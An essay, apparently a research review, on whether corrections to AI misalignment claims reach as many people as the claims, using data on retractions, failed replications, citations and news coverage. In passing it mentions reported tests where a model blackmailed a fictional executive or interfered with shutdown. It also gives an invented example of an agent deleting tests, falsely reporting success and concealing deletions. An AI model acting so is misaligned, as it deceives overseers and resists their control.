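# Attention to claims of AI misalignment and to their later corrections

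## What counts as a correction and how attention is measured

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers or users did not intend and would not approve. Researchers at AI companies, universities and independent testing groups look for such behavior and publish what they find. Some of their reports have drawn wide press coverage, including reports of tests in which a model threatened a fictional executive with blackmail or interfered with the mechanism meant to switch it off. Other researchers, and sometimes the original ones, have later disputed, narrowed or expanded some of these claims. If the later statements reach far fewer people than the first ones, the public and lawmakers may keep acting on claims that specialists have already revised. Whether a study finds such a gap depends partly on what it counts as a correction and how it measures attention.

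Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps) to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests and reports success. Nobody wanted that, so the behavior is misaligned, though in a minor way. Now suppose researchers set up this situation on purpose. They write a program that no honest repair can fix, give it to the agent 100 times, and find that the agent deletes the tests in 40 runs. This is a demonstration, which is a test scenario that researchers build and in which they observe a model misbehave. It is evidence of what the model can do under conditions the researchers chose. A headline can easily give the false impression that 40% is an estimate of how often the model deletes tests for ordinary customers.

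### Five events that people call "debunking"

Several quite different things can happen to the invented result after publication, and people tend to use the same word for all of them.

| Event | In the invented case | Does it imply that the original was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | A journal formally withdraws the paper | Sometimes, depending on the reason |
| Author's correction | The researchers recount and find 14 deletions, not 40 | Yes on the corrected point, but the conclusion may stand |
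| Failed replication | Another group runs the test 100 times and sees one deletion | No, though it lowers confidence |
| Reanalysis | A critic finds that the agent had instructions to remove anything blocking the program | The deletions happened; the dispute is over what they meant |
| Later model version | The company's next model deletes no tests | No |

Readers often take a retraction to mean that a finding was wrong, but journals also retract papers for other reasons, such as plagiarism, and a plagiarized result can be correct. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on retractions, listed plagiarism, duplicate publication and copyright infringement as grounds alongside unreliable findings (COPE, 2020). Its 2025 revision also covers unverifiable authorship and undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper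 mills, third parties, and more*. In *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021) tallied the reasons for 4,603 retracted research articles published between 2010 and 2015. The most common were duplication (15%), fake peer review (13%) and plagiarism (9%). Among the papers that had attracted substantial attention, however, the most common reason was unreliable results, at about a fifth, so retraction is a better indicator of a false finding for those papers than for papers that attracted less attention.

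*Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), limits corrections to errors of fact that someone should have recognized at the time of publication. Under its rules, "Matters of debate and evolving science and methods are not errors" and belong in letters, forums or new papers. When an honest mistake changes the conclusions, a journal may retract the paper and republish a repaired version. By this standard, much of the argument over AI demonstrations would never produce a correction notice, because the critics accept the logs but reject the interpretation. A study of AI claims therefore needs a broader definition, under which a correction is any later public statement that changes an earlier claim, whoever makes it.

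Replications and reanalyses differ in the data they use. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that works on research reliability, defines replication as asking the same question with independent data. A robustness check, which is one kind of reanalysis, addresses the same question by applying a different but justifiable method to the original data. Repeating the same analysis on the same data is a reproduction, and mostly catches careless errors. In AI research, critics often rewrite one instruction in a test and run it again, which falls between these definitions. This counts as reanalysis when the critic disputes why the model behaved as it did rather than whether it did.

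A single failed replication or dissenting reanalysis settles little. Miceli (2019), in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research*, summarized a US National Academies committee's view that one failed replication does not conclusively refute the original claim and one successful replication does not guarantee it. The best numbers come from SCORE, a program that checked published work in the social and behavioral sciences. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reported that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction. The rest were not necessarily false. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict. When they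 pooled each original with its replication, they could reject "no effect" in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method.

Reanalyses vary in a similar way. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. It is therefore ordinary for one competent analyst to disagree, even with respectable work. These figures do not carry over directly to AI. A researcher can easily rerun a model hundreds of times, so chance is a smaller problem than in a psychology laboratory. But two groups may differ in the exact wording of the task, the tools they supply or the version of the model, and any of these could explain why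 they disagree.

A later model's good behavior does not refute the finding that the old model deleted the tests. The developer may have fixed the underlying problem, or may have trained the new model on the test that revealed it, in which case similar behavior could persist in other situations. But the finding may no longer describe the systems people use. A statement that the new model doesn't delete tests still counts as a correction if people took the original claim to be about the company's AI in general.

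### How many people does a correction correct?

Three quantities decide the answer: how many people the correction reaches, how many of those had seen the original, and how many of those change their minds. The following numbers are invented. A claim that an AI system deceived its operators reaches 1,000,000 people. The correction reaches 100,000, of whom 60,000 had seen the claim. Half of the 60,000 update their beliefs, which makes 30,000 people, or 3% of the original audience:

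(60,000 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.03

Comparing only the sizes of the two audiences would give 10%, but 40,000 of the people who saw the correction had not heard the claim before. If the correction had persuaded everyone in the original audience who saw it, the figure would still have been only 6%, because the other 94% never saw it. The 3% is a share of the whole original audience of one million, including people who will have doubted the claim from the start.

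Real data on how many people see both a claim and its correction are rare, because researchers have to track the same people from one to the other. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, combined a survey with the web browsing records of 2,525 Americans. About a quarter of respondents (25.3%) visited at least one article on a national fact-checking site. But of the 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker specifically debunked, only three (2.7%) read that fact-check. This 2.7% corresponds to the 6% in the invented case, and it doesn't measure whether the fact-check persuaded its readers. Because it is based on only three people, the true figure could easily be twice or half as high. Browsing records also leave out whatever people learned from television or friends. Still, the gap between 25.3% and 2.7% is large enough that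 the total audience for corrections should not be used as a measure of how many misinformed people they reached.

### What the usual counts measure and miss

Most research on corrections relies on counts that somebody else already collects. None of them measures the overlap or the change of mind.

The most widely used measure of attention is the Altmetric Attention Score, from a company that tracks online mentions of research. It is a weighted count of mentions in sources such as news stories, blogs, social media and policy documents, in which a major newspaper adds more than a blog and a blog more than a social media post. Altmetric describes it as a measure of attention, not quality, and advises comparing scores only within a discipline. The exact weights are hard to determine. Davis (2021), in *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box*, tried to reproduce the score of a medical article that had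 one blog post and 25 tweets. Counting the blog post as 5 points and each tweet as 0.25 gave 11.25, and counting each tweet as a full point gave 30, but the displayed score was 25. Altmetric's chief operating officer replied that a tweet can be worth anything from 0.25 to just over 1, depending among other things on how often the account has already shared the same paper. Small differences between two scores therefore mean little, but a paper with a score of 500 has received much more attention than a retraction notice with a score of 5.

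The score has other limits that matter more for corrections. It counts praise and ridicule alike, although Altmetric has begun testing a feature that rates the opinion expressed in posts on X and Bluesky. A paper's score also rises when people share it to point out that a journal has retracted it, so Serghiou and colleagues separated attention before the retraction from attention after it. Sometimes a paper and the notice about it share one DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, which makes it impossible to tell their mentions apart. Maleki, Sormanen and Holmberg excluded such records from *Altmetric Footprint of Retracted and Corrected Publications* for that reason. The same problem arises when an AI company quietly edits a web page.

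Altmetric can track and score a work only if it has a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, a preprint number or an ISBN. Many AI safety results first appear as company web pages, and many replies to them as blog posts or social media threads, which often have no identifier. The richest data on corrections therefore cover journal science, which AI claims only partly resemble.

Counts of news stories are easier to interpret, and they include claims that never appeared in a journal. But they don't measure how many people read each story, so forty local sites carrying one wire report can outweigh a front-page article with more readers. A correction added to the foot of an existing article produces no new story, so the counts may miss it, even though everyone who opens the article afterwards can see it.

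Social media views come closer to measuring reach, though a view is one display of a post and one person may account for several. They also show how much the effect of a correction depends on its timing. X lets volunteers attach explanatory "community notes" to misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received notes with statistical estimates of how the same posts would have done without one. Over the next 48 hours, a note cut further growth in views by 13.5% but total views by only 5.5%, from an average of 2.89 million to 2.73 million. These figures imply that around 1.7 million views had come before the note appeared. A note attached to the claim itself solves the overlap problem for later viewers, but earlier viewers see it only if they return to the post.

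Citations record the attention of other researchers. They accumulate over years and reveal little about public attention, and Altmetric leaves them out of its score. A citation count also combines researchers who rely on a finding with those who warn against it. Serghiou and colleagues mention a study of 25 retracted papers by one anesthesiologist, in which 74% of the later citations did not clearly state the retraction. The rest did, but a simple count would still add them to the papers' apparent influence.

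### Corrections that make a claim more alarming

A correction can make the original claim less alarming (a weakening correction) or more alarming (a strengthening correction). The common terms, such as debunking, retracting and failing to replicate, describe only the first kind. In the invented case, a correction would be strengthening if the researchers discovered that their script had missed 30 runs in which the agent deleted the tests and restored them before finishing, so that the true figure was 70 out of 100 and some of the behavior looked like concealment. A single statement can both weaken and strengthen a claim, for instance by lowering the estimate of the harm and raising the number of incidents, in which case each part needs its own label.

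The sample needs corrections that strengthen the original claim as well as corrections that weaken it, because two explanations predict that weakening corrections will get little attention. Follow-ups of every sort may get little attention because they tend to be technical and arrive when the story is no longer new, or alarming news about AI may travel further than reassuring news. Weakening corrections alone can't distinguish these explanations. If strengthening corrections lose attention just as fast, the first explanation looks more likely, and the public will underestimate some dangers and overestimate others. If they spread as widely as the original claims, alarm probably drives attention, and public beliefs will drift toward fear.

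The comparison has to be between similar cases, because a large company's press release will get more attention than a critic's blog post regardless of content. Collecting cases by searching for the word "debunked" would also bias the sample, since it will find hardly any corrections that strengthen the original claim. Retraction data offer little help because a retraction can't strengthen a claim, so the test has to use AI cases, of which there are far fewer.

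## Counts of attention to retracted papers and their retraction notices

There is more data on retractions than on other kinds of correction. Each retraction has a date and usually a notice with its own identifier, and the Retraction Watch Database lists tens of thousands of them. Researchers have linked that list to Altmetric's counts to measure whether a notice gets as much attention as the paper did, and whether it appears while people are still discussing the paper.

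### The paper and its notice

Most retracted papers and most retraction notices get almost no attention. Serghiou and colleagues compared the Altmetric scores of 3,097 retracted articles with those of their notices (their abstract gives 3,008, the number with citation data). The median score was 0.50 for the articles and 0.25 for the notices, a difference of about one tweet. The article had the higher score in 1,056 pairs and the notice in 1,016. A single notice in the journal *Tumor Biology* slightly inflates the second count. It withdrew 103 papers at once, scored almost 400 points more than some of them, and may account for about a tenth of the pairs in which the notice scored higher.

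The results look very different for the 168 articles that scored above 20, which the researchers called popular. The article outscored its notice in 156 of these pairs, by a median of 30 points. In 109 of them the notice did not become popular, and ten notices received no attention.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose articles for their high scores. Articles chosen this way will usually outscore their retraction notices, even if articles and notices attract equal attention on average. If the researchers had started with the most popular notices, many of those would probably have outscored their articles. The 156 to 12 result is therefore weak evidence that people neglect retractions in general, but it is good evidence that the retraction of a famous finding usually doesn't become famous. This narrower point matters more for well-known AI claims. Some of the attention does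 carry over, since 59 of the 168 notices scored above 20, while three-quarters of all notices scored about 9 or less.

Serghiou and colleagues could separate attention before and after the retraction only for articles retracted in the year before they collected their data. Fifteen of these had been popular before the retraction, and the typical one had scored about three times as high as its notice did, though fifteen articles are too few for a precise ratio. But obscure articles often drew less attention before retraction than their notices did. Among all 275 articles in this comparison, the notice scored higher in 123 cases and the article in 79.

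These scores don't show whether the same papers made the news both times. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, counted mentions of 15,461 articles that journals had retracted individually rather than in bulk. News outlets mentioned 689 of them before retraction, 587 afterwards, and 1,013 in total, so 263 were mentioned both before and after. About 62% of the papers mentioned before retraction got no recorded news coverage afterwards. More than half of the papers mentioned after retraction (324 of 587) had no recorded news coverage before it. Altmetric misses stories that don't link to the paper, so the true overlap is probably larger. Still, the total amount of news about retractions clearly overstates the amount that follows up on earlier news.

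Maleki and colleagues studied a larger set of 34,191 retracted articles and 31,935 retraction notices. About 41% of the articles and 32% of the notices had attracted at least some attention. They also examined 1,276 correction notices and a group of retracted articles that were followed by a correction. They describe both groups as largely absent from news and policy documents. Of the correction notices and corrected articles, 17% and 8% respectively appeared in news, and 6% and 1% in policy documents. The description fits the policy figures, but 17% is high for news, given that only 6.6% of the retracted articles in Zheng and colleagues' data appeared there. Correction notices were also more likely than retraction notices to attract any attention (51% against 32%), perhaps because journals put more effort into prominent papers. Corrections receive less attention in total mainly because there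 are few of them, about one notice for every 27 retracted articles.

### Why attention runs out before the retraction

A retraction can prevent only the attention a paper would have received afterwards. Suppose a paper gets 500 mentions in its first month, 50 in its second, 5 in its third and none after that. A retraction at the end of the first month could prevent at most 55 of the 555 mentions, or about 10%. A retraction after a year could prevent none, no matter how clear the notice was or how many people read it.

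Most real retractions are closer to the second case. The median delay between publication and retraction was 457 days in Serghiou and colleagues' data, and the average was about two and a half years in Zheng and colleagues'. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) provides the best evidence on what happens during that delay. They matched each retracted paper with five unretracted ones from the same journal, with similar publication years, numbers of authors and author citation records, and tracked mentions over time on social media, in news, on blogs and in knowledge repositories such as Wikipedia.

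The early comparison covered the 2,830 retracted papers and 13,599 controls that could be tracked for at least six months. In the six months after publication, the retracted papers received more mentions on average than the controls on all four types of platform. This difference had disappeared shortly before retraction. Of the retracted papers, 80.2% had no mentions in the two months before retraction, and 93.6% had none in the last month.

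Many papers never get any attention, so those two percentages alone don't show that attention had already faded. But Peng and colleagues also looked at only the papers that were mentioned before retraction, and found that when retraction came more than seven months after publication, a very small share of those mentions fell in the final month before it. They also found that weekly mentions did not fall faster after retraction than before it. The pattern held in the social, life, health and physical sciences. Together with the early surplus, this is strong evidence that interest in the findings had mostly faded by the time the journals retracted the papers.

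A retraction attracts some new attention. In the six months afterwards, the retracted papers again got more mentions than the controls, but not when Peng and colleagues excluded posts about the retraction itself. In Zheng and colleagues' totals, the balance differs between platforms, and the figures for the period after retraction include mentions of the notices.

| Source | Mentions before retraction | Mentions after retraction | Share before |
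|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10,671 | 4,971 | 68% |
| X | 288,357 | 115,725 | 71% |
| Blogs | 2,674 | 3,914 | 41% |

Blogs are the exception, probably because some of them specialize in reporting retractions.

*Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (Dambanemuya, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) examined 67,124 tweets about 3,847 retracted articles and found that 31% came after the retraction. Some of these would have come anyway, since 27% of tweets about comparable unretracted articles came after the equivalent date. Only 41% of the tweets posted after a retraction contained a word such as "retract", "plagiarism" or "error", though these drew 51% of the likes. In a hand check of 140 tweets without any such word, 133 did not discuss a retraction, so more than half of the later tweets probably passed on the paper without a warning.

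Occasionally a retracted finding spreads more widely after the retraction than before. Serghiou and colleagues read the tweets about a *JAMA Pediatrics* article that concluded branding could get schoolchildren to eat healthier lunches. They found four approving or neutral tweets from before the retraction and 743 from after it. All but one of the later tweets were retweets of a single sentence suggesting that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies.

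### Whether publicity speeds up retraction

If attention brings scrutiny, widely discussed papers should be retracted sooner. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the retracted articles with the most mentions before retraction (at least nine news mentions, two blog mentions or four posts on X). They matched each one with three retracted articles that had no such mentions but came from the same broad field and had similar publication years, journals and author reputations. Journals retracted the articles with heavy news or X coverage significantly faster than the matched articles. Articles with heavy blog coverage were also retracted faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

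Publicity may not be the cause of the faster retractions. Honest mistakes accounted for 61% of retractions in the group with heavy news coverage and 32% in its comparison group, and journals retract papers faster for mistakes (783 days on average) than for falsification (1,142 days) or self-plagiarism (1,291 days). Zheng and colleagues did not match papers by reason for retraction. On the other hand, a paper that is retracted later has more time to collect mentions, which would tend to make retraction look slower for heavily covered papers. Zheng and colleagues make no causal claim.

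They also compared the 144 articles that had at least four news mentions after retraction with retracted articles that had none. Yearly citations to the heavily covered articles rose relative to the others, by a factor of roughly 1.9 in their statistical model. Blog and X coverage made no significant difference. The study did not separate citations that rely on a paper from those that criticize it, so it is unclear whether news of a retraction leads more people to rely on the flawed paper. For 79% of the 144 articles, the coverage included mentions of the retraction notice, so some of the extra citations may well come from editorials and discussions of what went wrong.

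### Selected papers, unknown readers and critical posts

Retracted papers are not a random sample of wrong ones. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post from the University of Regensburg, estimates that journals have retracted only 0.02% to 0.04% of all articles, whereas 40% to more than 80% of the rest may be unreliable. Even if far fewer were unreliable, journals would still never retract most unreliable papers. Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the early popularity of retracted papers. Exaggerated or mistaken results may be more exciting, or popular papers may attract the critics who find the errors. If the second explains most of the extra attention, that attention is not evidence that false findings spread further than true ones. Comparing a paper with its own retraction notice is less vulnerable to this problem, but it still covers only papers whose faults somebody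 found.

None of these studies counted readers. Shamsi, Lund and SeyyedHosseini (2022), in *Sharing of retracted COVID-19 articles*, tried to estimate the audience of 39 retracted articles from the follower counts of accounts that shared them. They give the audience as potentially hundreds of millions of readers and followers in their abstract, and as potentially more than 50 million followers for nearly 70,000 tweets in their discussion. Such totals double-count people who follow two of the accounts and include followers who never saw the posts. Counting posts can make a retraction look better publicized than it was. Dambanemuya and colleagues found that automated accounts posted 56% of their tweets about retracted articles after the retraction, but that these tweets drew only 23% of the likes those accounts received. Many of these bots seem to exist to announce retractions, and few people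 respond to them.

Attention before a retraction would be less harmful if most of it were critical, but the studies appear to disagree on whether it is. Zheng and colleagues report negative mentions before retraction for 89% of the articles with heavy news coverage and 70% of those with heavy X coverage. Peng and colleagues searched 42,766 tweets posted before the retraction dates for words that might signal doubt, and had three annotators read the 7,036 matches. All three agreed that 720 were critical. Even if every tweet settled by majority vote was also critical, the total would be under 3% of the 42,766.

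The difference comes largely from the methods. Zheng and colleagues used software that scores emotional vocabulary, so a story that accepts a paper's findings about deaths or side effects could register as negative. Their percentages are also of articles, not individual mentions. Peng and colleagues' annotators looked for doubts about the research itself, so their figure is the better guide, at least for Twitter. A larger share of tweets were critical for retracted papers than for the controls, but most early posts about the retracted papers expressed no doubt.

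### AI claims with and without a retraction procedure

Journals also retract some papers about AI. In May 2025 the Springer Nature journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that ChatGPT substantially improved students' learning. Within a month the paper had almost 400,000 accesses and an Altmetric score of 365, the education researcher Ben Williamson says in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). The journal retracted it on April 22, 2026, because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to Government Technology (2026). Williamson posted the news on Bluesky and LinkedIn, and US media approached him for comment, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*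 (2026). The retraction took almost a year even though the paper's claim about AI was favorable, so long delays before correction are not limited to alarming claims.

A second case shows that a journal can demand data and retract a paper if it doesn't receive them. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) reports that an American Psychological Association journal retracted a paper about generative AI and confidence at work five months after publication, because its only author refused to share data with the editors.

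No editor has that power over preprints, which researchers post before peer review, or over the company web pages where many AI safety results first appear, including system cards (documents in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran). Usually only the authors can decide to withdraw a preprint, and a company can leave a disputed blog post online indefinitely. Serghiou and colleagues also excluded preprints, so their ratios of attention are not estimates for AI claims.

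The result for popular papers probably holds in the same direction for AI claims. The AI claims that people argue about are by definition the ones that became famous, and a follow-up to a famous claim will usually be less famous, whether or not it supports the claim. The gap could be wider than for journal papers, because a critic's blog post lacks the publicity that a retraction notice gets. Databases list the notice, bots announce it, and the reference manager Zotero warns researchers who have saved the paper. The gap could be narrower when the critic has a large following, or when the original researchers publish the correction where they published the claim.

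The findings on timing are harder to apply to AI claims. Public interest in an AI test probably fades much as interest in a journal paper does, since that process doesn't depend on peer review. But critics can post a reanalysis of an AI claim within days, and Peng and colleagues found that attention was most clearly exhausted in papers retracted after more than seven months. An early correction may still reach people who haven't yet heard the claim, though they may not draw the right lesson from it. *The Lancet* retracted a study of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment within a month of publishing it in 2020. Dambanemuya and colleagues note that the paper still drew more than 29,000 Twitter mentions, and that people kept citing it online as proof that scientific institutions are incompetent or corrupt.

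## Citations and news coverage after a finding fails to replicate

Journals retract only a small fraction of doubtful findings. More often, another group repeats the work, gets a different answer and publishes it in a separate paper, while the original carries no notice of the disagreement. Most disputed AI claims are handled the same way. To find out who notices these contradictions, researchers have counted newspaper articles to measure what reached the public and citations to measure what other scientists took up.

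### Newspapers

In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) took the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that newspapers covered most in the 1990s and followed each topic in the scientific literature until 2011. Seven of the ten were the first to study their question. Later work refuted or strongly weakened the findings of six of those seven, and the main conclusion of the seventh now looks unlikely. Two of the other three studies held up.

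Newspapers ran 223 articles about the ten studies but only 57 about 67 related studies. Of those 57 articles, 36 covered topics on which other research had questioned the famous finding, but only one reported that the finding had weakened. That article, published in the *Washington Post* in 2007, reported that the advantage of carefully managed medication seen in a large trial had disappeared within three years.

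A 1999 *Lancet* paper received the most coverage of the ten, with 37 articles. Its six adults with ADHD appeared to have 70% more of a protein called the dopamine transporter in one part of the brain than healthy adults, and an article in *The Boston Globe* presented brain scans as a possible test for the disorder. Eleven later studies and a meta-analysis did not support the difference. Newspapers covered only one of the eleven, in three articles. That study had found less of the protein in people with ADHD, but none of the articles mentioned that this contradicted the earlier result.

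Ten studies of one disorder are a small sample, but members of the same group later examined 4,723 studies that linked twelve diseases to risk factors or biological markers. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) compared each study that newspapers had covered with a later meta-analysis of the same question. The meta-analyses confirmed 76 of the 156 covered studies (48.7%). They confirmed 18 of the 53 studies that were the first on their question (34%) and 58 of the 103 later ones (56%).

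Newspapers published 234 articles about the 35 initial studies that did not hold up. On the same 35 questions, 398 follow-up studies found no effect or the opposite effect, and newspapers covered only one of them, a dopamine study that found the opposite effect. Two of the three newspapers that reported it had also reported the original claim. Only four articles reported that any of the 35 findings had not held up, and all four were about a 2003 paper in *Science* which claimed that a gene variant makes people more prone to depression after stressful events. Newspapers had published 50 articles about that paper. They published none about eleven failed replications of it, and the four articles appeared when a meta-analysis in *JAMA* contradicted the paper in 2009.

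"Did not hold up" is broader here than "false", because Dumas-Mallet and colleagues also counted a finding as disconfirmed if its effect was in the right direction but more than twice as large as the meta-analysis found. They searched only the month after each study appeared, so they missed later features about failed ideas, and they did not include television. They also assumed that newspapers had not covered studies in minor journals, after finding no coverage of the 560 studies just above their cut-offs. These limits could change the numbers somewhat, but probably not enough to close a gap of 234 to 4.

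### Citations by other scientists

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals, and 21 social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change significantly after the replication results came out, even though scientists have more reason than newspaper readers to keep track of contradicted findings.

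Reports of this result overstated it. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, described the papers that replicated as "cited 153 times less", and Newswise described the others as "cited 153 times more". The difference is 153 citations, not a factor of 153, as Gelman pointed out in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had already used "153 times less" themselves.

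In the same post, the communication researcher Carol Ting raised the more serious objection that the comparison wrongly treats every paper whose replication missed the usual significance threshold as a false positive. Gelman agreed. Some of the papers counted as failures are probably right, but random misclassification would usually shrink a real gap rather than create one. The main reason for doubt is that the gap may not be general. In the psychology project taken alone, it is small and not statistically significant. According to Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage 'less likely to replicate'* (2023), a machine-learning study of more than 14,000 psychology papers found no association between citations and replicability, although papers with more media coverage were less likely to replicate. In systems biology, by contrast, reproducible models seem to be cited more.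 *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* estimated that they got 3.4 more citations on average for 2013 to 2020, though reproducing a computer model is a different test from repeating an experiment. Overall, the evidence that unreliable papers attract fewer citations is poor, and the evidence that they attract more is limited to a few dozen prominent papers.

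Studies have found that a failed replication has at most a modest effect on a paper's citations. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that one project had tried to replicate by 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by an estimated 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, analyzed 95 replications from the same project and also found that citations changed little.

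In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 papers, all of which had failed to replicate. They used each paper's earlier citations to predict how many it would have received without the failure. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% below the predicted 24.1, and the gap grew with time. But because the sample included no successful replications for comparison, part of the gap could have another cause, such as a general loss of trust in the methods these papers used. Von Hippel's comparison with successful replications removes any trend that affected both groups equally, which may be one reason his estimate is lower. Even if the failed replications caused the whole gap, the papers still received about 86% of their predicted citations.

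### What the later citations say

Warnings from other researchers account for few of the citations that papers receive after failing to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure or mentioned conflicting evidence. von Hippel reports that fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication attempt. His figure is probably lower because the project published 100 replications in a single article, which a researcher looking up one of the originals could easily miss.

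In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of five psychology papers after prominent replications contradicted them. The replications involved many laboratories, had 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies, and found essentially no effect. For a paper claiming that facial expressions influence emotions, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 88% in the year before the replication to 78% afterwards, while the share that opposed it rose from zero to 7%. For the best-known paper on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task, the share of supportive citations barely changed, from 79% to 77%. Three years after the replications, 41% of articles that cited the facial expression paper also cited its replication, compared with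 18% for the ego depletion paper.

In one case, more than 88% of the articles that cited a lesser-known 2014 paper on ego depletion also cited the replication. This is probably because the replication used a version of that paper's procedure, so anyone who knew the paper well enough to cite it was likely to know about the replication.

Scientists can have good reasons to keep supporting a finding after a failed replication. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited both the original study and the replication and still supported the original, and 31 of them gave a reason. Across all the articles that cited both, 45 of 58 arguments were that the two studies differed in method or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Disputes over AI demonstrations, including the reanalysis of the shutdown experiments, are often about the same point. Such arguments may be right,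 but readers can't judge them if an article doesn't mention the contradiction. Most of the articles that cited the two best-known papers didn't mention it.

All these studies begin with findings that researchers have retested, which leaves out many influential findings. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found an eligible replication for only 24.

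### Surprising results are more often wrong

Arithmetic partly explains why wrong findings become famous. Suppose scientists test 1,000 unlikely ideas, of which 100 are true, and 1,000 plausible ideas, of which 500 are true. Their experiments detect 80% of true effects and give a false positive for 5% of false ideas.

- The unlikely ideas produce 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are wrong.
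- The plausible ideas produce 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so 6% are wrong.

If journalists and scientists prefer surprising results, they will pick wrong ones more often, even if nobody prefers errors and the experiments are done with equal care.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest a less innocent explanation, that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They cite prediction markets in which researchers bet on the replications before anyone ran them. Papers that the bettors doubted had more citations, and the bets predicted the outcomes well, so reviewers could presumably have had the same doubts. But a commenter on Gelman's post noted that the pattern could arise without lower standards, for the arithmetical reason already given. Newer data also make it less clear that reviewers could have known. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social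 and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), human and machine predictions correlated only modestly with replicability (a median correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be perfect). Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say that their data cannot establish the cause.

### Why the contradiction gets less coverage

Surprise explains which findings become famous, but not why so few people hear that they failed to replicate. A contradicting study usually has several disadvantages at once. It comes second, often reports no effect, and tends to appear in a less prominent journal with less publicity. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues' data help separate the effects of these disadvantages.

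They divided the studies into those about lifestyle risks, such as smoking or diet, which readers can act on, and all others, such as studies of genes or brain scans.

| Type of study | First studies with newspaper coverage | Later studies with newspaper coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 5 of 39 (12.8%) | 58 of 600 (9.7%) |
| Other | 48 of 366 (13.1%) | 45 of 3,718 (1.2%) |

Outside lifestyle research, first studies were about eleven times as likely as later ones to get coverage. Journal prestige doesn't fully explain this, because the preference for first studies remained when the researchers compared papers in journals of similar impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal). The preference was not significant in the five most prestigious journals, but these had published only 83 of the relevant papers. Coverage also rose steeply with impact factor for both first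 and later studies. The lifestyle figures suggest that journalists will return to a subject if readers can use the answer.

Newspapers are less likely to cover a study that finds no effect, even when it is the first on its question. They covered 53 of the 231 first studies that reported an effect and none of the 174 that reported no effect. Some of this difference may reflect where the null results were published, but the difference makes it unlikely that contradictions go unreported only because they come later.

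The ADHD cases show that null or reassuring results can still make news. Newspapers ran 24 articles on a 1994 study which found that sugar does not make children hyperactive, and 16 on a later meta-analysis with the same conclusion, presumably because so many parents believed the opposite. In 1998 three articles reported a study that linked Ritalin in childhood to later cocaine use. The next year 18 articles covered a study which concluded that such drugs protect against addiction. Thirteen of them mentioned the earlier claim, and six treated it as refuted. The second study may have received far more coverage because it had a striking finding of its own. When its authors reported in 2008 that they saw no effect in either direction, newspapers ignored them, even though the journal had about twice the impact factor of the one that had published the protective result.

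A large batch of failed replications can also attract news coverage, as happened with the psychology project that von Hippel studied. *Forcing a Deterministic Frame on Probabilistic Phenomena* (Ting and Greenland, 2024) criticizes that coverage for treating single replication attempts as definitive.

The role of publicity is the least certain. Gonon and colleagues found more coverage for studies from higher-ranked universities and suggest that powerful press offices help, but neither newspaper study recorded which papers had a press release. Replications are also hard to publish in prominent journals. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a study of 100 high-impact journals in which replications made up 1% of published studies.

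### Designs that could separate the causes

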